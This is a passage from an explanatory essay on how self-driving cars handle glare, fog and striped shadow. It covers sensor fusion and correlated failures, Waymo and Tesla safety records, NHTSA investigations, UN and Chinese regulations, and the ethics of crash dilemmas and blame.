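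Radar wavelengths are several hundred times the width of a typical fog droplet, so radar passes through fog with little loss. Waymo says radar can detect objects through the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure cameras.

Radar produces a blurred picture because its waves are long. The narrowest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a 10-centimetre antenna, that is about 2.2 degrees, or nearly 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres, so a stopped car and the sign gantry above it can merge into one echo. Radar can't tell them apart by speed either, because everything that stands still approaches at the car's own speed.

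Radio waves can also bounce off a crash barrier and make a vehicle appear where there is none. Engineers can set the software to ignore stationary echoes, which reduces false braking, but the car may then miss a broken-down lorry. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us* also says that radar has errors of its own and needs to be combined carefully with other data. Newer imaging radars use more antennas to produce a sharper picture that includes height.

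### When two sensors disagree

In an August 2025 post, Musk extended his objection from radar to lidar. He argued that both reduce safety through "sensor contention", because if they disagree with the cameras, it is unclear "which one wins" (quoted in Electrek, 2025).

The sensor that is more reliable in the current conditions should win, and there is a standard way to calculate this. Sensor fusion combines the signals into one estimate. For each sensor, the software needs two probabilities: how often it gives this report when an obstacle is there, and how often it gives the same report when the road is clear. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio, and Bayes' rule then says

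odds of an obstacle = earlier odds × camera ratio × radar ratio

Suppose the chance of a stopped vehicle ahead is 1% before either sensor reports. The radar then returns an echo, which it does for 90% of stopped vehicles and 1% of clear roads, so an echo is 90 times as likely when a vehicle is there. The camera reports a clear road, which in good light it does for 5% of stopped vehicles and 99% of clear roads, so that report is only about 0.05 times as likely when a vehicle is there. Combining the two readings gives about a 4% chance of a stopped vehicle, so the car should probably not brake hard.

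Now suppose the sun is in the lens and the camera overlooks 80% of stopped vehicles. Its ratio rises to about 0.8, and the same pair of reports gives a 42% chance of an obstacle, so the car should slow down. But if the software doesn't detect the glare and uses the good-light figures, it still calculates a 4% chance and the car drives on. Many newer systems train one neural network on all the signals together, so no engineer sets these ratios by hand. The network still needs enough examples of glare to learn when to give the camera less weight.

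Simpler rules for combining two sensors illustrate Musk's concern. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a hazard misses fewer hazards but inherits the false alarms of both. If the camera causes one false alarm every 1,000 kilometres and the radar two, the car may brake for nothing three times in that distance. A car that brakes only when both sensors agree has fewer false alarms, but it fails to brake for a real hazard if either sensor misses it. Extra sensors therefore improve safety only when the car combines their data well. Musk makes the stronger claim that they reduce safety.

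### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

Advocates of more sensors sometimes multiply failure rates. If a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a lidar misses one in 1,000, both should miss the same obstacle only once in a million. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed)

The second term equals lidar's ordinary miss rate only if the two failures are independent.

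Suppose two sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 in clear weather and half of them in thick fog, and that 1% of obstacles appear in fog. If their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss about one obstacle in 400, almost always in fog. Each sensor's overall miss rate is about 0.6%, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss for only one obstacle in about 28,000. That estimate is about 70 times too low because it ignores that fog raises both sensors' miss rates at once.

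If glare replaces the fog, the camera still misses half of all obstacles, but the lidar misses only one in 1,000. Multiplying the two sensors' overall miss rates now gives the correct joint rate, about one in 167,000. Lidar therefore compensates for the camera's misses much better in glare than in fog, even though the camera is equally bad in both.

Sensors can also fail together for reasons other than weather. The same computer may process both signals, or the same calibration error may place both sets of objects in the wrong lane. For some tasks, only one type of sensor works, so there is no second failure rate to multiply. Dolgov said that Waymo's sensors are "not backups to each other", although the company also advertises redundancy. Both can be true, because lidar and radar can back up the camera in detecting a lorry but can't confirm that a traffic light is red.

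### A lane test from 2018

A student experiment shows how hard these effects are to measure on a real road. *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* (Burnett, Schimpe and colleagues, 2018) describes the University of Toronto car that won the first year of a student self-driving contest. The team tried three ways to find the lane. Two searched camera images, one with a hand-designed filter and the other with a small neural network. The third searched lidar data for the strong infrared reflection from lane paint.

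The team recorded drives on private roads near its institute, marked the true lane lines by hand and measured how far each method's lane centre was from the true one. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) sideways error in metres.

| Method | Sunny | Shadows | Overcast | Lens flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, filter | 0.137 | 0.223 | 0.098 | 0.274 |
| Camera, neural network | 0.138 | 0.213 | 0.092 | 0.355 |
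| Lidar | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.301 | 0.165 |
| Filter and network together | 0.134 | 0.206 | 0.098 | 0.183 |
| Filter and lidar together | 0.141 | 0.232 | 0.083 | 0.131 |

As expected, lens flare (a form of glare) raised the neural network's error to 0.355 metres, while lidar's stayed at 0.165 metres, almost the same as on the sunny course. Adding lidar to the filter halved the filter's error.

Under shadows, lidar did worst, with an error of 0.417 metres against 0.213 for the network. The shadows can't have caused this, because lidar supplies its own light. Burnett and colleagues attribute it to the worse condition of the road on that course, and they suspect that a wet road caused lidar's poor result under overcast skies. But if the shadowed course had a worse road than the sunny one, some of the cameras' extra error may also come from the road. Separating the effect of the shadows from that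 of the road would require driving the same road with and without shadows.

Assuming independent errors and ideal weights, the formula for combining two sensors predicts an error of 0.141 metres for the filter and lidar together under lens flare, and 0.197 metres under shadows. The team measured 0.131 and 0.232. Under shadows, adding lidar gave a slightly worse result than the filter alone. The team had set the weight of each method in advance, so the software could not reduce lidar's weight on this road, where it was less reliable. This is a small but real example of the contention Musk describes, and better weighting is the obvious fix.

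Combining the two camera methods also reduced the lens-flare error to 0.183 metres, so much of the benefit of adding a second method came from different software, not a new type of sensor. However, a test of one car on one private site is limited evidence. The network had to be tiny because the contest rules banned graphics processors, and both lidar and neural networks have improved since. In the contest itself, the team used the filter alone.

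More recently, Waymo said it found while training its models that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much," said Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software. Waymo is in a good position to run that comparison, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. It gave no numbers and didn't distinguish glare from fog or shadow.

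### What a robotaxi carries, and what its record shows

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (Waymo, 2024). Their fields of view overlap all around the car and reach up to 500 metres.

Waymo pairs its extra sensors with good cameras. Waymo (2026) describes a 17-megapixel image sensor that can pick out detail in deep shadow while headlights shine straight at it, and cleaning systems that keep the lenses clear. Short-range lidars add distances to what the cameras see. The cars also carry detailed maps, which the company says help in poor visibility. For striped shadow, the map may matter as much as the lidar, because a map that shows where the lane runs gives the car a reason to reject a shadow edge that points somewhere else.

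Cost has long been the main argument against adding these sensors. Dolgov says each generation of Waymo hardware has been drastically cheaper than the last, and that today's lidar price has "a fairly short shelf life" (Electrek, 2026). Waymo's new system also uses fewer than half as many cameras as the previous one.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. An outside analysis by Teoh and colleagues, cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police.

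Waymo's crash record offers some evidence on lane-keeping, because a car that drifts off the road will often hit a kerb, pole or tree with no other vehicle involved. Waymo counts two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with 72 expected from the human benchmark. Shadows therefore rarely cause its cars to leave the road and injure someone. However, the benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, and city streets may have little in common with a fast country avenue.

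The published totals are not broken down by lighting, so a weakness in low sun could easily go unnoticed. Suppose Waymo's cars drove 1% of their miles into a low sun and were five times as likely to have an injury crash on those miles as on the rest. Given the average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the rate would be about 3.2 in low sun and 0.64 in other conditions. That weakness would reduce Waymo's overall advantage only from 83% to 82%.

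Jang also cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that did consider lighting. Vehicles with automated systems had fewer accidents than human-driven ones in most matched conditions, but 5.25 times as many at dawn or dusk. The study grouped driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, and dawn and dusk bring dim light as well as low sun. It therefore doesn't measure how well Waymo's sensors perform, but it is a reason to ask for crash data by lighting condition.

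The record also cannot show how much of Waymo's safety comes from lidar and radar, because Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in their maps, software and service areas too. A fair test would remove one sensor type and keep everything else the same.

### Tesla's removal of radar

Tesla came close to running such a test on public roads. In May 2021 it began building cars without forward radar, and it later switched off the radar in older ones. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla's engineers reportedly tried to talk Musk out of the change, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

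Musk's position is narrower than his public slogans. In private messages to Electrek's editor, he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He objected to ordinary radar and said that no high-resolution radar existed. The editor pointed him to high-resolution radars already on the market and got no reply on that point. In his 2025 post, Musk also blamed sensor contention for Waymo's cars being unable to drive on highways. By February 2026, Waymo was describing an expanding network of freeways.

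The best public evidence on Tesla's removal of radar concerns false braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an investigation into 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead. Many said it happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. The agency found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data corresponded with the mid-2021 switch from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone.

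This fits the idea that radar had been overriding the cameras when they mistook shadows for obstacles. But Tesla had also only recently begun relying on its camera software alone, and complaints rose with publicity about recalls and the investigation itself. Tesla did not bring back the radar, but it changed the software in early 2022, and reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency identified no collisions and closed the case, but noted that closing it did not rule out a defect. If shadows were a cause, the software changes seem to have fixed much of the problem.

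NHTSA's investigation into poor visibility, which covers nine crashes, also touches on radar. In the letter that asked about photon counting, the agency requested everything connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had already handed over. NHTSA wrote that the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and to changes in the software that detects poor visibility.

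The document's contents are not public. Electrek's writer supposes from its title that it shows radar detecting things the cameras miss, but Playtech points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. Outsiders have little else to check his guess against. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the agency's page for the case had 55 documents, nearly all of them either blacked out or containing Tesla's requests for secrecy.

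The same letter also asks for Tesla's own tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, with any comparisons between versions. If Tesla drove the same routes in glare and fog with and without radar, the results could show how many hazards the radar caught and how many times it made the car brake unnecessarily.

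## The case for a vehicle that knows when it cannot see

Radar works in fog but cannot detect lane lines, which a camera finds easily on a clear day but may lose in fog. Many safety engineers conclude that no set of sensors will cover every condition, and that a car therefore also needs software that detects when its perception has become unreliable (degradation detection) and a safe way to stop depending on it (a fallback). The argument applies to both Tesla's cameras and Waymo's mixed sensors. NHTSA is examining how Tesla's degradation detection software performed in crashes.

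### Hazards without a fault

Car safety standards long concentrated on faults, such as a dead sensor or corrupted memory. ISO 26262 is the main standard for these. But a camera can work as intended and still produce an image that the software misreads. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. China issued a recommended standard of the same name in 2023. An unofficial guide, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), summarises the Chinese standard as covering hazards that arise without a fault, from functional insufficiencies or foreseeable misuse.

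A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system's design, either a task it performs too poorly or a gap in its specification. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that turns this weakness into a dangerous action.

On a tree-lined road, the insufficiency might be a lane detector that gives too much weight to long, straight edges, which does no harm on most roads. The triggering condition comes on a clear afternoon, when the edge of the trees' shade runs along the road 80 centimetres inside a worn lane line. The detector reports the edge of the shade as the lane line, and the car steers by it. The car's diagnostics detect no fault because every component is working. A gap in the specification could have the same result. If the requirements mention only "daylight, dry road", a team can pass all its tests on open motorways without ever driving under trees.

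ISO 21448 also separates known hazards from unknown ones, and much of the testing it describes is meant to find the unknown ones. Tree shadows are a known hazard, since carmakers list them in their manuals. A manufacturer can address a known hazard by improving the system, restricting where it works, handing control to a person or making misuse less likely. A warning in the manual is a weak form of restriction, because the driver has to remember it and judge when it applies.

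### How a car checks its own sensors

The simplest checks use software to measure the image. One is the share of pixels at their maximum value, which jumps when the sun shines into the lens. Another is contrast, which can be calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the brightness by the average. Suppose white paint is five times as bright as the asphalt and fills 2% of the image. In clear, even light, the contrast is 0.52. If fog adds light three times as bright as the asphalt across the whole image, the contrast falls to about 0.14, even before counting the light that the fog blocks. An alarm threshold between these two values would detect the fog.

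A car can also check how far its sensors reach. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires Level 3 lane-keeping systems to check their detection range continuously. For example, it says a system could confirm that its sensors have detected at least one object as far away as the manufacturer says they can since the car started. This tests everything from the lens to the software, but on an empty road there may be nothing to detect.

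A neural network can learn from examples to recognise bad patches in an image. Abhishek Bajpayee describes one called ClearSightNet, from the chip maker NVIDIA, which marks regions of each image as occluded or as having reduced visibility. Occluded regions contain no useful information, because mud, dust or snow covers the lens or the sun has saturated the pixels. Regions of reduced visibility contain some useful information, but rain, droplets, glare or fog has degraded it. The network also calculates what fraction of the image is affected.

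The car can use this result to prevent automated driving from starting, ask the driver to clean the lens, or give less weight to camera data from the marked regions. The last use would supply the step missing from the earlier fusion example, where the software failed to detect the glare. ClearSightNet is also fast, taking about 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds a frame on Xavier, an older NVIDIA car computer. Bajpayee gives no figures for how often it misses a blocked lens or flags a clear one.

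Another approach is to compare independent estimates. In the Toronto students' lane test, the camera filter had a typical error of 0.137 metres on the sunny course and lidar had one of 0.167 metres. If the errors are independent, the two estimates typically differ by

√(0.137² + 0.167²) = 0.22 metres

An alarm set at three times that difference, or 0.65 metres, would rarely sound by chance. But a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it could drift across about three-quarters of that space before the alarm sounded. The comparison also doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

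Software can estimate its own uncertainty. One method is to train several networks separately and compare their estimates. If five networks all place the left lane line between 1.70 and 1.79 metres from the centre of the car, the image is probably easy to read. If glare spreads their estimates from 1.2 to 2.4 metres, the car should not steer by the average.

### Why striped shadow is harder to flag

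All of these checks work best when the image has lost information, but a road striped with shadow still produces a sharp, detailed image. In the contrast example, if half the road lies in sunlight ten times as bright as the shade, the contrast rises from 0.52 to about 1.06. A check designed to catch fog therefore gives the striped road about twice the score of the same road in even light.

| Check | Sun in the lens | Fog | Striped shadow |
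|---|---|---|---|
| Share of saturated pixels | Rises sharply | Little change | Little change |
| Contrast | Falls where stray light spreads | Falls | Rises |
| Network trained on blocked or hazy regions | Has a clear target | Has a clear target | Finds nothing blocked |
| Comparison with lidar or radar | Reveals missed objects | Radar helps; lidar fades too | Reveals false obstacles, but helps less with lane lines |
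| Spread among several networks | Likely to rise | Likely to rise | May stay small if all make the same mistake |

Engineers could train a second network to recognise scenes in which the lane detector is likely to make mistakes. They would collect moments when the detector's output differed from a precise map and use them as training examples, so the network could learn only from mistakes that someone had found. Training it to find shadows would be less useful, because lane detectors detect lanes correctly on most shaded roads and an alarm for every shadow would sound on almost any sunny drive.

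Comparing several networks may not help either. If five networks were trained on the same images, all five may mistake the edge of the shade for the lane line and place the line 0.95 metres from the car. Their agreement would then look like certainty even though they are all wrong.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) tested how false perceptions affect safety by putting errors directly into the information that passes from perception to control. In each simulation, automated cars crossed an intersection without traffic signals while other vehicles drove across their path. There were 8,695 normal simulations and 9,661 with one of six kinds of error. Missed objects, blind regions, late information and objects placed at the wrong angle all raised the odds of a collision.

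Phantom objects raised them too, which suggests a false obstacle can be more than a nuisance. The simulations do not show how often light causes such errors, because the team deliberately left out the sensors and the causes of sensor faults.

Software can detect some misreadings by checking the lane's width, even when image quality doesn't reveal them. If the left line appears to jump from 1.75 to 0.95 metres away while the right line doesn't move, a 3.5-metre lane appears to shrink to 2.7 metres. Roads rarely narrow that much in an instant, so the software can reject the new line. Striped shadow calls for this kind of check, which tests whether the interpretation makes sense. The check is less useful where the road has only one painted line, or where the shadow's edge drifts across the lane so gradually that the width never jumps.

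### Slowing, handing over or stopping

A detector's usefulness depends on how the car responds to it. The mildest response is to slow down, and Regulation 157 ties speed to the distance at which the sensors can reliably recognise a target. To drive at 90 km/h, a car needs a forward range of at least 75 metres. That matches the distance covered in half a second (12.5 metres) plus the distance covered while braking to a stop at 5 metres per second squared (62.5 metres). If glare cuts the range to 50 metres, the limit falls to 70 km/h. Slowing helps less when the car misreads a shadow, because it can still follow the wrong line at the lower speed.

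When slowing is not enough, the fallback depends on the level of automation.

A Level 2 system can hand over control immediately, because the driver is already supposed to be watching the road. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers these systems, requires the car to notify the driver at once when it detects that it has left the conditions it was built for, and to withdraw its assistance in a controllable way. If a front tyre starts to cross the lane line at that point, the system must avoid a sudden loss of steering support and warn the driver with a sound or vibration. The regulation sets no minimum time for the driver to take over, and how long people really take has to be measured in experiments. At 90 km/h, the car travels 25 metres during each second of delay.

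At Level 3, the driver may be doing something else, so Regulation 157 sets timing rules for the car's request that the driver take over. The car gives a visual signal along with a sound or vibration, and must escalate the warning within four seconds while it keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

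At 90 km/h, the car covers 250 metres in those ten seconds and another 78 while braking, so it may have to drive almost 330 metres in the conditions that set off the alarm. If the sun has blinded its camera, a car with working radar, lidar or a detailed map still has something to steer by, while a car with only cameras has much less unless some of them still have a clear view. Level 3 manufacturers therefore have a further reason to install more than one kind of sensor. The regulation lets the car begin stopping immediately after a severe failure, but the loss of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation.

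A Level 4 car has to stop by itself, and where there is no hard shoulder to pull onto, it may stop in the lane. On a fast avenue with trees close to the road, a stationary car is itself a hazard. Low sun could also halt many robotaxis at once, because every car heading west meets it at about the same time. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, which took effect on 30 October 2026, require the operator to send someone to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

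Every fallback carries some risk, even when a false alarm triggers it, so setting the alarm threshold means trading off different risks.

### Rules for low sun and for shade

A manufacturer can avoid some of these alarms by keeping the system out of conditions it handles badly. Low sun is well suited to such a rule because the car can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and its location, and it gets its direction of travel from navigation.

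Suppose the system may not drive when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 20 degrees to either side of straight ahead. At a latitude of 50 degrees, around the equinox, the sun is that low for about an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset, or a sixth of daylight hours. The 40-degree window covers a ninth of all directions. If trips were spread evenly over the day and in every direction, the rule would affect about 2% of daylight driving. Commuters would notice it more, as would drivers in the north in winter, when the sun stays low even at noon. In Copenhagen, it reaches only about 11 degrees in midwinter.

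The rule would sometimes apply needlessly, when clouds or a hill hide the sun, so the car could check it against the number of saturated pixels. Its big advantage is that it works in advance. Under Regulation 157, when a handover is foreseeable, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. If low sun counted as such an event, a car travelling at 90 km/h towards a bend that turns into the sun would ask at least 330 metres before the bend, while its camera could still see.

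A rule against driving in shadow would be unworkable by comparison. Trees, bridges, buildings, signs and passing lorries all cast shadows, so on a sunny day the system would hardly ever be available. On the tree-lined road described earlier, the car enters or leaves a shadow five times a second. Switching the system on and off at each edge would be worse than leaving it either on or off, and Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to prevent such rapid switching.

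A narrower rule might exclude mapped stretches of tree-lined road in sunny weather. That is feasible, but the shadows change with the hour, the season and the growth of the trees. Without evidence of which shadow patterns cause errors, the manufacturer would have to make the rule far too broad, and it would exclude many moments when the system would have driven well.

### What the UN and Chinese rules require

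Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It requires the car to detect and compensate for environmental conditions that reduce its detection range. The manufacturer must describe how the car does this, and the approval process assesses the method. The sensing rules do not mention glare or striped shadow by name. Glare clearly falls under the detection-range requirement, as does fog, but a striped shadow that the software mistakes for a lane line may not, because the car can still recognise a vehicle at the usual distance.

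Another clause is more relevant to shadows: "A single perception malfunction without failure should not induce hazardous event." ISO 21448 is based on a similar idea. The manufacturer must explain its design strategy and demonstrate that it is safe, but the clause does not require any particular test with shadows.

Regulation 157 allows Level 3 lane-keeping only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate traffic in opposite directions, which excludes most tree-lined country roads. The automated system in use on these roads is therefore likely to be driver assistance, which Regulation 171 covers in countries that apply the UN rules.

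Regulation 171 is stricter about detecting a blocked sensor than about detecting difficult light. The system must be able to detect sensor blockage that affects safe operation. For the other limits that the manufacturer declares, the 2024 text says only that the system "shall aim to detect" them, a wording it uses for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. Its guidance lists fog, time of day and light conditions as possible limits. If the system cannot detect a declared limit, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that this does not affect safe operation. For striped shadow, a manufacturer could argue that the attentive driver will correct any mistake, although the regulation warns that drivers are likely to watch a system less closely the better it works.

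China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. TechNode lists its subjects as the driving task, human-machine interaction, notices to users, safety assurance and remote assistance, and does not list degraded sensing separately. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems* reported that the draft required Level 3 systems to perform risk manoeuvres independently, which suggests a fallback similar to the UN's.

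An earlier Chinese draft guideline on market access for connected cars, *智能网联汽车生产企业及产品准入管理指南（试行）*, dealt with light more directly. It required manufacturers to include lighting and weather when defining the conditions in which a system may operate, and required the car to detect automatically whether those conditions still hold. For low sun, a manufacturer could meet the first requirement with a clock and a map. For striped shadow, the manufacturer would also need a detector that can distinguish a harmless pattern from one that the lane software will misread.

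The 2026 standard does not cover driver assistance. According to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), a separate mandatory standard for those systems applies in China from 1 January 2027 and sets requirements for functions, data recording, safety guarantees and user training.

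## The case that the deeper problem is ethical

Some philosophers and social scientists think the hard part of automated driving is moral. A regulation can require a car to warn its driver when glare blinds the camera, but people would still have to decide whether the driver deserves the blame for a crash two seconds later, and what the manufacturer owes a pedestrian who happened to be there. On this view, mistaking a shadow for a lane line is an ordinary engineering problem that better cameras, sensors and software will gradually reduce, but the moral questions would remain even if the engineering were excellent.

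One version of the argument is about crashes the car can no longer avoid, in which its software may determine who gets hurt. Another is about who is responsible for failures and whether the people put at risk have consented. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that crash dilemmas have dominated public and academic debate, although responsibility for crashes is also an ethical challenge.

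### Choosing whom to hit

The debate about unavoidable crashes borrows from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that began with the philosopher Philippa Foot. In her case, a trolley's brakes fail. The driver can let it kill five workmen on the track ahead or steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the car version, the person who dies to save the others may be the car's passenger.

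Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, put such choices to about 1,900 US residents in six online surveys. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, average approval was 23%.

Far fewer people wanted to own such a car. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member was 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

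People want others to ride in cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but prefer a car that protects them for themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. They warn that a law requiring self-sacrifice could lead to more deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars. Suppose automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and a sacrifice rule would prevent ten more. If the rule delayed adoption by a year, those ten extra lives a year would take a century to make up for the 1,000 lost. However, the surveys were done in 2015 and asked about imaginary cars, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the attitudes they found may not last.

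Members of the same team then built the Moral Machine, a website described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). In each session, visitors saw 13 crashes, each with two possible outcomes, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The crashes differed in nine factors, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people in danger, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

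To separate the factors, the team calculated how much each one changed the probability that visitors would spare a character, averaged over all the others. Being young rather than old raised that probability by 0.49, so visitors spared the young about 75% of the time in a straight choice between the two. They also strongly preferred saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer, but only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers.

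These preferences varied between countries. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a group that includes Latin America. Favoring the young also conflicts with official guidance in Germany, where an ethics commission said in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues do not claim that policymakers should adopt the majority view, and they acknowledge that the volunteers may not be representative of their countries.

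Visitors also know exactly who is in the road and who will die in each scenario. Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable.

### Why critics prefer to talk about risk

The critics mainly object to the assumption of certainty. A camera that can lose a pedestrian in the shade of a tree can't be relied on to tell whether she is 8 or 80. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) mentions the fatal Tesla crash described earlier, in which the software mistook a white trailer for sky. If the software never detected the trailer, it had no ethical dilemma to resolve.

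The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich adds that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a trolley dilemma, while a car moving too fast to avoid a crash probably lacks the control to choose its victim. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) sets out this argument and then replies to it.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that reasoning about risk is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". Krügel cites them and Goodall, who proposed treating the subject as risk management, among the critics of a debate that still centres on certain outcomes. Road traffic is risky rather than deterministic, and a focus on unavoidable accidents leaves out how likely an accident was.

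A self-driving car distributes risk among road users even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose it moves slightly to the right to keep clear of lorries, and this raises the chance of hitting a cyclist from one in ten million passes to two. No single pass involves a dilemma, but a fleet that makes 100 million passes a year would hit about 20 cyclists instead of ten. Himmelreich argues that everyday situations such as crosswalks raise the hard questions, and that a society has to agree on the answers because they affect everyone. Brookings has published a similar argument that design choices about how these vehicles learn matter far more morally than the trolley problem.

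### What the dilemmas can still show

Keeling accepts, for the sake of argument, that no car will ever face a trolley case. He compares these cases to the ideal gas law, which helps explain real gases even though no real gas is ideal. Similarly, a simplified dilemma can isolate one moral consideration.

If only the number of deaths mattered, a surgeon should kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think this is wrong, although they accept steering a trolley towards one workman to save five. Something other than the death toll must therefore matter, perhaps the difference between killing and letting die.

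Keeling applies the point to a motorcyclist who is skidding towards a crowd. An automated car could brake and let the skid continue, or drive into the motorcyclist and save the crowd. He thinks the car is morally permitted to brake, even though more people will die.

He answers the objection about risk with a standard formula for decisions under uncertainty:

expected value of an action = Σ (probability of each situation × value of the outcome in that situation)

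A self-driving car's perception system can estimate how likely each outcome is, but someone still has to decide how good or bad each outcome would be. Keeling argues that trolley cases help with that decision, which is the same whether or not the outcome is certain.

A shadow shows how the two tasks fit together. Suppose a car is too close to stop before a dark patch that has a 10% chance of being a person, whom the car would kill. It could swerve, but would then have an 8% chance of killing a cyclist in the next lane. If all deaths count equally, swerving is slightly better, with 0.08 expected deaths instead of 0.10. But if killing someone outside the car's path counts as one and a half times as bad, the expected harm of swerving rises to 0.12, and the car should stay in its lane.

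Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a stricter rule, based on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed, that a car should not swerve to avoid someone if doing so puts others at risk. If a better sensor showed with certainty that the dark patch was a person, both of the weightings above would have the car swerve, but Lawlor's rule would still keep it in its lane. If the sensor showed that the patch was only a shadow, all three approaches would keep the car in its lane.

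Keeling also concedes to the critics that there is a problem with turning trolley cases into instructions for cars, as some philosophers have tried to do. Derek Leben, for example, proposes that a car compare everyone's chances of survival and choose the action that is best for the person worst off. If braking gives a passenger a 90% chance and a pedestrian 20%, while swerving gives them 50% and 40%, the car swerves, because that raises the lowest chance from 20% to 40%. Keeling objects that a car may not know how many people are involved, let alone their chances of survival. He wants philosophers to identify what matters morally and engineers to take it into account in their designs.

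This defence of trolley cases is reasonable, but it gives them only a small role in the problem of striped shadow. On a tree-lined road, the main difficulty is usually estimating the probability that a dark patch is a person, and thought experiments can't provide that estimate.

Some critics also object to the surveys themselves. According to Nyholm, the philosopher John Harris argues that society should decide matters of life and death through careful moral and legal deliberation, not from gut reactions to cartoons. Nassim JafariNaimi complains that the dilemmas reduce ethics to numbers and leave out people's place in the situation. Nyholm thinks the comparison is worth making, if only because its flaws help show what matters in real crashes. One thing it leaves out is who was responsible for the danger.

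### Blaming the driver

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed an Arizona road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the crash to introduce the problem that the person nearest the controls may take the blame for a system they could barely control. This problem also applies to driver assistance.

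A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one crucial part of the system, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but the control room's design had given them the wrong information, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters.

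A driver on a tree-lined road can be in a similar position. If the car follows the edge of a shadow without an alert, the driver has to infer the error from the car's movement. If the system disengages instead, the driver has to take over when the car is already in difficulty.

The manufacturer can reply that a Level 2 driver accepted the job of watching the road. That is a good reply when the driver was asleep or reading messages, though a weaker one when the driver was attentive but had no realistic chance to correct the error. Even inattention may not be entirely the driver's fault, since the UN regulation on driver assistance warns that people are likely to watch less closely as systems improve. A manufacturer that can predict this has some duty to design for it.

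A fair judgment therefore depends on what the driver knew, what the car communicated and whether there was enough time to act. The fact that the system disengaged before the crash does not establish any of these.

### When nobody seems responsible

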